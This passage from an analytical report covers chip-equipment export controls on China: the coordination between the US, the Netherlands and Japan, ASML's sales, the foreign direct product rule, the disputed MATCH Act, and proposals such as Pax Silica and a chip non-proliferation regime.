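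Poland and the Czech Republic went from being CoCom targets to applying the EU's new controls. Both look like successes, but they also joined NATO and the EU, which offered them far more than Wassenaar did and demanded far more in return.

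## How the United States brought the Netherlands and Japan into chip-equipment controls

The machines that make advanced computer chips come from very few countries, so those countries' governments could restrict sales without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. The United States restricted its own sales to China in October 2022, before the other two countries agreed to follow. The Netherlands and Japan both adopted controls within a year, but their controls are narrower than the American ones.

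### Who makes which machines

Machines build a chip's circuit layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition tool first lays down a film. Another tool coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called resist, and a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on it by shining light through a patterned plate. After a developing step, an etching tool cuts away the film that the resist leaves exposed. Cleaning tools remove the residue, and inspection tools look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. Making one chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

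| Equipment | Main suppliers | Governments whose refusal matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, for the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the next best | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron; the Dutch firm ASM for some deposition | United States, Japan and, for some tools, the Netherlands |
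| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | United States above all |

ASML has about 83 per cent of the lithography market. Nikon and Canon, both Japanese, have most of the rest, mainly in machines for older chips.

In the worked example, five suppliers sold the same machine, so any one of them could replace the others. But a chip factory needs different machines for different steps, and an etching tool can't do the work of a lithography machine. The countries that supply the machines for any one step can therefore block production together, even if everyone else keeps selling. The Netherlands can do this alone for chips that require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. For etching, the United States and Japan both have to refuse to sell, because Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms.

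### Why the United States moved first

The first important refusal required only the Dutch government to act. In July 2019, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), the United States persuaded it to cancel a licence for ASML to ship EUV equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. The Dutch did not need a new rule because Wassenaar's list already covered EUV. ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024.

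American controls on SMIC itself were looser at first. In December 2020 the United States put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But officials would by default refuse licences only for equipment uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. This figure, known as the node, is an industry label for a generation of chips, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. By the end of that period, officials had approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

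The October 2022 rules applied to all of China and were meant to stop Chinese companies from making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below and similarly advanced memory chips. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any factory in China with eleven types of machine that are useful only for such chips, and officials would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned. For many other machines, which can make both older and advanced chips, exporters needed a licence only if the factory made advanced ones. SMIC therefore lost access to both groups of machines for its 14-nanometre factories but could still buy the second group for its 28-nanometre ones.

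The United States consulted its allies but imposed controls before they had agreed to join. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) gives two reasons for not waiting. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and the United States wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

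The United States could impose controls before the Netherlands and Japan did because no foreign firm yet made a substitute for the 11 types of machine, so the outsiders' share in the leakage formula was zero. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these markets because developing a rival machine could cost billions of dollars and win few customers. But with American firms barred from selling to China, the investment might have become profitable. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

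American firms had lost market share before when American controls were tighter than other countries'. CNAS's *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020) notes that their share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005.

### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. The governments did not publish it, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that, as part of it, the Dutch and Japanese agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from selling substitutes for the equipment that American firms could no longer sell.

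The first part kept other suppliers from undercutting the American restrictions. The second covered machines that American firms don't make, which the United States could not have blocked by restricting its own products.

There is no public record of a side payment comparable to the satellite launches that Russia received, but the Dutch government had its own reasons for controls. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter of 8 March, included in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), that controls on chip technology were meant to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last aim is partly commercial, since a country that fears its customers will copy its machines loses less by refusing to sell the best ones.

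### How the Dutch redefined a controlled machine

Schreinemacher told parliament that she would have preferred to act through Wassenaar, but Russia could block the Dutch proposals there, so the Netherlands would also draw up a national list.

Wassenaar's list covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated by a formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light / numerical aperture

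The numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the lens can focus light. Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for these machines. That is above the 45-nanometre threshold, so they are not controlled. The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), kept the threshold but set K at 0.25. This gives about 36 nanometres for an immersion machine, which is therefore controlled. A DUV machine without water, with an aperture of 0.93, comes to about 52 nanometres and is not controlled.

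Both versions of the formula give the limit for a single exposure. A factory can make finer features by printing one layer in several passes, each with part of the pattern. Chinese factories have used DUV machines this way to make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently than with EUV.

The Dutch order added an accuracy test for immersion machines, requiring a licence only for those that could align a new pattern to within 1.5 nanometres of one they had already printed. This covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models but not the older NXT:1980i. The order also covered some deposition tools, and specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed equipment. The government expected only 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

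### Japan's list and the later extensions

Japan's rules covered more steps of production. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists 23 types of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The draft rules applied to exports to every country, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. But Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* says exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan could therefore treat Chinese buyers more strictly without naming China.

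The Netherlands extended its list twice. In September 2024 it added more immersion machines, including the NXT:1980i. ASML expected no impact, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024), probably because the United States already required licences to send this model to certain advanced Chinese factories. The extension gave the Dutch government its own say over sales that Washington had been controlling.

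In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its export controls, along with a few tools for other steps in chipmaking. In November 2025 some of the Dutch controls moved to the EU's common list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Every EU country must now require a license to export the most accurate immersion machines. The controls on the less accurate machines and on the inspection tools remained Dutch national controls.

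| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broad rules took effect | October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment covered | 11 types at first and over three dozen by 2025; many more for advanced factories | Advanced immersion lithography and some deposition; more lithography in 2024, inspection in 2025 | 23 types across six steps |
| Destinations | China as a whole, plus stricter rules for named companies | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with simpler licensing for 42 |
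| Servicing | Americans need a licence to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories | No comparable general rule; listed parts, software and technology need licences | No comparable general rule |

The Dutch and Japanese rules are less provocative because they do not single out China, but they also make it harder to tell how strict each government is. Dutch officials decide case by case and can approve or refuse the same machine depending on the buyer. Neither country has an equivalent of the Entity List that bars a named company from buying ordinary equipment as well as advanced tools.

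Legal powers explain some of the difference. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) finds that allies often lack equivalents of American tools such as the Entity List. But it also finds that they can generally control some advanced equipment beyond the regimes' lists, so some of the remaining difference is by choice.

Servicing may be the most important gap. Chip factories rely on the manufacturers of their machines for repairs and maintenance, so a government that can stop this work keeps some influence after a sale. *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that no ally had restricted services to blacklisted Chinese companies as broadly as the United States had. American officials have asked ASML to stop maintaining some machines in China, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that this would violate the company's sales contracts. Breaking contracts with customers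 that have already paid is much harder for a company than accepting a ban on future sales.

### What China bought between the rules

Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after. Both governments announced their plans months in advance, which gave companies time to adapt but also let Chinese factories buy equipment before the controls began.

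The five big toolmakers' sales to China rose 66 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, or 39 per cent of their revenue. The shift toward China was especially clear at ASML.

| China's share of the machines ASML sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| DUV without immersion | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

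China's share of ASML's revenue in 2024 was lower, at 36 per cent, because China could not buy the most expensive machines. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the same share for Applied Materials and 44 per cent for Tokyo Electron.

American firms were also selling more, so these figures do not simply show sales shifting from American to allied suppliers. The committee's figures imply that a little over $20 billion of the $38 billion went to the three American companies, between $11 billion and $12 billion to ASML, and just under $6 billion to Tokyo Electron. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* also found that the American firms' revenue had grown faster in China than elsewhere every year since 2016.

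CSIS thinks Chinese factories most likely bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM both said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Some toolmakers instead told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers fill a backlog of Chinese orders. Both explanations could be true, and the annual totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish them.

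#### Sales to companies on American blacklists

Sales to Chinese companies that were already on one of three American blacklists are a better measure of the gap. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold these companies $786 million of equipment, about 4 per cent of the toolmakers' China sales. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, or 21 per cent of its China sales, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, or roughly 26 per cent.

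Tokyo Electron and ASML's combined sales to such companies had more than tripled since 2022. The committee says in its main text that the American firms' sales fell by 56 per cent, but it says in a note that they grew by 16 per cent. The fall is more plausible because it fits the revenue shares the committee gives.

These figures still exaggerate how far allied firms replaced American ones. The United States kept adding companies to its lists, so a longstanding ASML customer could enter the count without changing what it bought. ASML's lithography sales also could not have replaced American ones, because its main products have no American competitor. Those sales show that Dutch and American restrictions differ, but they are not leakage in the sense of the worked example. Tokyo Electron's sales are closer to leakage, since it makes many of the same kinds of tools as Applied Materials and Lam.

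Chinese buyers adapted to the Dutch controls by switching to an older ASML machine. After the controls began, their orders for ASML's two newest immersion models fell to zero, while orders for the next best model, the uncontrolled NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The NXT:1980i can also help make 7-nanometre chips. By the time the Netherlands started requiring export licences for it in September 2024, many had already gone to China.

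This does not mean the controls failed, since even the committee, which wants much tighter ones, said that China's capacity to make advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020. In early 2025 ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to blacklisted companies were running below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. A few months of sales are not enough to show whether the two firms were being more careful or their customers had bought enough.

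### The foreign direct product rule

American companies could also avoid some controls by shipping from their own factories abroad. In 2020, KLA's chief executive said that a new American rule would affect the tools the company made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, American firms' equipment sales to China in 2016 were worth 1.1 times what the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which suggests that about two-thirds of the equipment was shipping from other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that avoiding controls was originally a large part of the reason. The United States was losing factory work while China still got the equipment.

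The foreign direct product rule is meant to prevent this by applying American licensing requirements to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A version issued in December 2024 covers foreign-made chip equipment that contains a chip produced with American technology or software.

Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching tool in South Korea for a restricted Chinese factory. The tool's electronics contain chips, and almost any modern chip involved American technology at some stage. If the rule covers this type of tool, the company needs an American licence, even though the tool never passes through the United States. The rule also applies to tools that American, Dutch and Japanese companies make in places such as Malaysia and Israel.

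The United States exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar countrywide controls. A Japanese company shipping from Japan therefore applies for a license from its own government, which has more reason than Washington to consider Japanese jobs and can't easily ignore the effect on Japan's relations with China. The exemption also spares the Dutch and Japanese governments the embarrassment of having Washington decide what their companies may sell. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* interprets the Dutch extensions of export controls as a way to keep control over the country's leading chip-equipment companies.

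Under the joining condition, the exemption counts as a penalty avoided. The United States gives up little by granting it, and a country can lose it if its controls no longer match American ones. In the CoCom era, foreign companies tried to avoid American re-export rules by designing their products without American parts. That is much harder under the new rule, which can cover a machine that contains just one chip made with American technology.

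The exemption is a weaker incentive to go further, because once a country has it, matching the American rules on older equipment or servicing earns it nothing more. Many of the 33 countries also make little or no chip equipment, so they gave up few sales to qualify. To get the important suppliers to do more, the United States would have to offer something else or threaten to remove the exemption. The House committee recommends using incentives first and the rule if they fail, and a 2026 bill in Congress would put more pressure on allies to match American controls.

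### South Korea and Germany

*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* identified South Korea and Germany as the next countries to recruit. South Korea has a small but sophisticated equipment industry, and Germany makes essential parts for other countries' machines.

South Korea's main interest is in making chips, and its two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have factories in China. The United States gave both companies waivers to keep sending restricted equipment to those factories. South Korean firms have cut exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, their government has not enacted matching controls of its own. The December 2024 rule applied to South Korean tools anyway. Washington may therefore get much of the restraint it wants without South Korea's agreement, but it has to detect violations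 with less help from a government that never adopted the rule.

The clearest example of Germany's importance is Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts. ASML has said it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss ended the relationship. Germany could therefore stop ASML's production, but it does not need to, because the Dutch already control exports of the finished machines. The danger is that German firms could supply parts to Chinese toolmakers, which lack optics of that quality.

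In 2023 the Dutch government asked other EU countries to support its controls, but warned that many would see no immediate reason to copy them because so few countries have this equipment. Since November 2025 Germany has had to apply the controls that moved to the EU list, but not those that remain only Dutch. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that fear of Chinese retaliation is the main argument in Germany against a tougher policy.

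### Why allies have more to lose than in the Cold War

Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10 per cent of the CoCom countries' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some toolmakers are even more exposed to China, which accounted for 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue, though one company's revenue isn't directly comparable with a country's trade.

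China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, and has restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has told South Korea that companies could lose access to Chinese rare earths if they export equipment containing them to American military contractors. A government deciding whether to restrict one type of machine therefore has to consider how retaliation could affect industries unrelated to chips.

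Fear of the target country is also less widely shared than it was in CoCom. Japan has a territorial dispute and a long history of conflict with China, but China does not directly threaten the Netherlands or Germany. In the model, the Dutch would gain less security than the Americans from each machine withheld from China. That may be why the Dutch have restricted the most advanced equipment but have been slower to restrict the rest.

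The United States no longer has the leverage that postwar aid gave it over Western Europe. It also lacks a committee like CoCom, whose decisions applied to every member at once. Washington negotiates with each ally separately, which helps explain why Chinese buyers had months to stock up on equipment between one country's rules and the next country's.

Toolmakers may lose less by refusing to sell to China than their current sales there suggest. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that if China were excluded from growth, the demand would remain and customers would build the factories elsewhere. ASML's finance chief said similarly in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers rather than on sales to any one country. This argument supports restricting advanced equipment more than it supports restricting older equipment. Companies in Taiwan,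 South Korea and the United States want to expand production of advanced chips, but CSIS notes that many firms outside China are reluctant to invest in older ones because they expect Chinese factories to produce too many. If China could not buy the older machines, toolmakers might lose some of those sales altogether.

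## The dispute over forcing allies to match US chip-equipment controls

Dutch and Japanese controls still permit some sales and repairs that American companies may not carry out, and Washington has mostly relied on asking both governments to tighten them. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allied countries that make important chip equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If a country missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own restrictions to that country's companies.

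On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was still before Congress. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had just announced a direct appeal to American lawmakers, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

### What the bill would control

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would first give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. Equipment would qualify if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make enough of it, at a quality comparable to the market leader's, to meet 75 per cent of their current demand. In the CoCom era, the foreign availability test counted supply from any uncontrolled source abroad. Officials applying the bill would ignore what Dutch and Japanese firms sell, because the bill is meant to stop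 those sales.

Some equipment would be on the list from the start, including every immersion DUV machine. Dutch officials now decide case by case whether to license these machines for China. The bill would require a policy of refusing licenses for the whole country, except for factories that foreign companies already own there.

The rules for certain Chinese companies are broader. Suppliers could not send anything subject to American export law to a factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, even if the factory makes only older chips. SMIC would therefore lose the ordinary tools it can still buy for its 28-nanometre factories. Chinese toolmakers would lose access to American and allied parts.

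The bill also covers servicing, which it defines to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Banning servicing could matter as much as banning new sales, because it would make it harder for Chinese factories to keep running the immersion machines they have already stocked up on.

After 150 days, the two departments would have to certify, for each allied supplier, either that it had adopted controls with the same practical effect or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine American security. In the second case, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to the country's equipment, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American parts. It could lift them once the country had matched the American rules, and would have to reimpose them if the country later weakened its own.

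The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by Republican Michael Baumgartner, is somewhat milder.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
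| Expiry of the law | None | After five years |

The Senate's deadline is shorter than the time either Japan or the Netherlands needed to bring its rules into force after the understanding of late January 2023, and the House's is longer than both. Japan needed about 180 days and the Netherlands about 220, even though both had already agreed in principle. But a longer deadline gives Chinese factories more time to stock up, so both texts require officials who want an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

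The House version also specifies that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match, which protects American firms from being restricted before their foreign competitors. The United States took that risk in October 2022, when it imposed controls before its allies did.

### The route through the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so legislators often attach measures that might not get their own vote. *Tech* (2026), a July news article from Senator Banks's office, reported that the MATCH Act was expected to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a version of the act.

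By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In a letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, supporters asked negotiators to keep the chip measures in the final text. Negotiators were still working on the wording in late November, so the deadlines and lists above could change.

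### Why supporters want a deadline

FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, describes an "allied gap" in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), in which American companies give up sales that allied companies can make, and China gets its equipment anyway. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Ricketts's office, adds that the bill would close loopholes for servicing and for particular companies.

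The complaint is plausible because each refusal to sell raises the profits of the firms still selling, as the worked example shows. Tokyo Electron's sales to blacklisted Chinese companies also support it, according to figures from the House Select Committee on China, whose chairman co-sponsored the bill.

The argument about lost American sales doesn't apply to ASML's lithography machines, which have no American competitor. For these machines, supporters have to rely on their other argument, that China is still getting equipment it could not make itself.

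The American position may also be inconsistent. A reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, pointed out that Congress wants to bind ASML while the administration has not substantially updated its own controls since December 2024. The administration also spent much of that time debating whether to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. If it allows such sales, it will struggle to persuade an ally to stop selling China the machines used to make advanced chips.

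### European objections

A Dutch member of parliament asked the government about the bill eight days after its sponsors announced it (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). This was the first of several such exchanges that spring. According to the comment on ChinaTalk, the government held that each country should be responsible for its own export controls. In June the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made this case to the US commerce secretary and members of Congress. He called it "exceptional" for him to lobby Congress in this way (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026).

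In September Jetten was confident of reaching a compromise with Washington, but by 18 November his government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, in a statement to POLITICO cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

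That warning is only slightly exaggerated. The bill covers any chip equipment that China cannot make well enough and in sufficient volume, which probably includes ASML's older lithography machines as well as its immersion models. ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories in China, but few other factories there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

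The European Commission took the Dutch side at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies should be "agreed, not imposed". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, who joined by video. These details come from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reports that the EU shared Washington's security aim but objected to coercion.

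Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). ASML sold to companies on American blacklists, but Dutch law allowed those sales, so Šefčovič may have meant only that goods Europe restricts do not escape its controls. The two governments disagree about which sales to forbid, and better enforcement would not settle that.

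ASML says a ban would speed up the growth of China's own equipment industry, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. Zeiss, which supplies ASML's optics, warned that a ban would disrupt chip supply chains and place a disproportionate burden on European companies. Both companies have sales to protect, but ASML's prediction matches the leakage formula, in which a denial gives new producers a reason to expand. The bill's sponsors partly anticipated this problem, and their bill would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. That would slow the toolmakers at first, but it would also give them more reason to make the parts in China.

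### When the sales may be lost anyway

Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands could lose the profit from its chip-equipment sales whether or not it joined the US controls, so protecting that profit would be a weaker reason to stay out.

Suppose the targeted sales earn the Netherlands $3 billion a year in profit, and the Dutch value keeping the machines from China at $1 billion. They would need more than $2 billion in side payments to stop selling. Now suppose they expect the United States to try to block the sales itself, with an 80 per cent chance of success. Refusing to join would then preserve only a fifth of the profit on average, or $600 million. But joining would also add only a fifth of the security gain, or $200 million, because the machines would probably not reach China anyway. The minimum side payment therefore falls from $2 billion to $400 million.

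So the threat greatly reduces the side payment needed to persuade the Netherlands, but doesn't eliminate it. The Senate bill itself describes an agreement using "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable path, but doesn't name any incentives. Officials would have to outline some to Congress within 90 days.

The threat does not reduce the other drawbacks of matching US controls. China is more likely to punish a government that adopts a ban than one that the US has overruled, so the Netherlands might prefer to be overruled. If it matched the controls, it would keep formal authority over its licences, as it does under its current exemption from the foreign direct product rule. But it would have to refuse nearly all applications, so that authority would be worth much less than it is now.

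Whether the threat would work depends on how both ASML and the government respond. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year, down from 36 per cent in 2024. If the $9 billion at risk is most of that fifth, defying the United States would endanger roughly $36 billion of other business. ASML would probably comply unless European law forbade it.

European governments ordered their companies to defy Washington over the Siberian pipeline. The EU now has a blocking statute, which can prohibit companies from obeying the foreign laws it lists, and an anti-coercion law that allows tariffs and other trade restrictions in response to economic pressure. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels was considering countermeasures. Tariffs seem a more credible threat than a blocking order, which would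 subject ASML to conflicting American and European laws. ASML also could not build machines for anyone if it lost essential American parts.

Jetten also sought support from other leaders. In Paris on 2 December, he called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. President Emmanuel Macron, beside him, said Europe "must show solidarity" when a member faces economic pressure, but did not name the United States or any measure he would support. Chen (2026) reports both leaders' statements in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, citing Reuters for Jetten's plans.

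### Designing out American parts

ASML depends on the United States partly because it makes components there. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes light sources for its lithography machines, and an ASML factory in Connecticut makes other major modules. American law applies directly to what those sites ship. Under the House substitute, officials would have to consider whether DUV light sources, lasers and optics are chokepoints. If one of them is, the United States could stop many sales by restricting that part, without claiming authority over a whole Dutch machine.

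Tokyo Electron builds its main tools in Japan and is probably less exposed. The House text also mentions the generators and matching networks that supply radio-frequency power to etching tools. American companies are strong in these, but Japan's Daihen makes them too. Another Japanese company, Gigaphoton, competes with Cymer in DUV light sources.

Both versions of the bill would give the United States jurisdiction over any machine with American content, however little, or with even one chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. A toolmaker that cut the American share of its machine from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would still be under American jurisdiction. To avoid it, the toolmaker would have to remove all American content and do without almost all modern chips.

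This weakens the incentive to redesign a machine in the short term but does not remove it, because replacing the American parts would still protect a company against a sudden cut-off. If American officials could no longer stop production by withholding a light source, they would have to rely on fines, exclusion from the American market, and the cooperation of foreign courts and customs officers. A European government would also find it easier to tell ASML to ignore an American order if the machine no longer needed parts from San Diego.

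Satellites provide a partial precedent for designing out American parts. In the 2000s the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered satellites that it advertised as free of parts subject to American arms export rules, and customers launched several on Chinese rockets. The line ended after American investigators found that some components were controlled after all. Strict rules can therefore lead a major manufacturer to design around them, but doing so completely is difficult. Replacing American parts in a lithography machine would be harder still, because a replacement part has to meet tolerances of around a nanometre and customers must requalify their production. Companies would be more likely to make such changes in a new generation of machines than in current ones.

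In a letter to Congress in early December, Dutch members of parliament argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

### What Japan and South Korea have at stake

Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. The supporters' argument about fair competition applies most directly to Japan, because Tokyo Electron competes with US toolmakers. Japan also has more to gain in security than the Netherlands from denying China advanced chips. But Tokyo Electron relies heavily on Chinese customers, and Japan is exposed to Chinese retaliation. The joining condition therefore doesn't clearly predict whether Japan would join.

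The bill would be harder on South Korea's toolmakers than on its chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix could still receive equipment at their existing Chinese factories, because both versions exempt plants that foreign companies own when the law takes effect, but new factories would not qualify. South Korea has not adopted controls like the American ones, so it would be further from compliance than Japan or the Netherlands if officials decided that its firms made covered equipment. Its government would then have to weigh the trade of a fairly small equipment industry against possible Chinese retaliation on much larger industries.

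### Pax Silica and proposals for a new regime

The United States could negotiate with some of these suppliers through Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined by the end of February 2026. The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign the declaration there.

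The declaration's signatories promise to cooperate on investment and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It contains no control list or licensing rule, so it places no binding limits on exports. Qatar and the Emirates suit the declaration's purpose because they can offer capital and energy, but their refusal to sell chip equipment would not reduce China's supply. The group may be most useful for export controls as a source of side payments, if Washington offered investment or secure mineral supplies to countries that tightened their rules. Any such bargain would need to include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

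Other proposals would create binding commitments among suppliers. In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, and Emily Weinstein argued for a new regime of "techno-democracies". It would let members control technology for broader strategic reasons than the existing regimes allow, and Russia would have no veto. Ford's smaller groups of like-minded countries would work similarly. For chip equipment, such a group could begin with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, then add Germany and South Korea. It would still have to settle the disagreement over older machines that has divided the first three since 2023. A common forum would at least help them introduce rules on the same day, so Chinese buyers would have no gap to exploit.

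Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, goes further in a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for governing advanced AI. He treats today's chip controls as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime for AI, modelled on the nuclear one. An international agency would certify how countries regulate the most advanced AI systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without this certification could not import advanced chips. He also proposes a joint project by the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI.

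| Proposal | Whom it would admit | Main inducement | Would it bind exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | No new group; applies to every allied maker of covered equipment | Relief from American controls | Yes, through national or American law |
| Pax Silica | Partners across the AI supply chain | Investment and secure supplies | No |
| Wolf and Weinstein's regime | Democracies that supply the technology | Joint rules without Russia's veto | Yes, through national law |
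| Belfield's chip agreement | Countries with certified AI regulation | Access to advanced chips | Yes, by treaty |

Belfield's agreement offers buyers access to chips they badly want, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to civilian nuclear technology. In principle, it could include China, unlike a club of democracies. But access to chips is a weak incentive for a country that can make its own, and a threat to withhold them works only if every capable supplier takes part. The agreement would therefore depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan choosing to restrict sales for years, including to countries they do not fear. If an American law overruled two of them on equipment, they might comply for now but become warier of a treaty that gave Washington more control over their exports.

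## China as a maker of its own chip equipment

China is the target of American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip equipment, and it is now also the newest supplier outside those controls. CoCom's members had the same problem. They could ask Sweden not to sell listed goods to the Soviet Union, but they could not ask the Soviet Union to stop supplying itself.

No side payment is likely to solve this. Other outsiders agreed to stop selling to another country, but China would have to stop equipping its own factories, which would make it less secure. Admitting China to a regime meant to deny it equipment would also give it a veto and notice of every refusal. The three governments can still influence how fast Chinese toolmakers improve and what Chinese factories can buy in the meantime.

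### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

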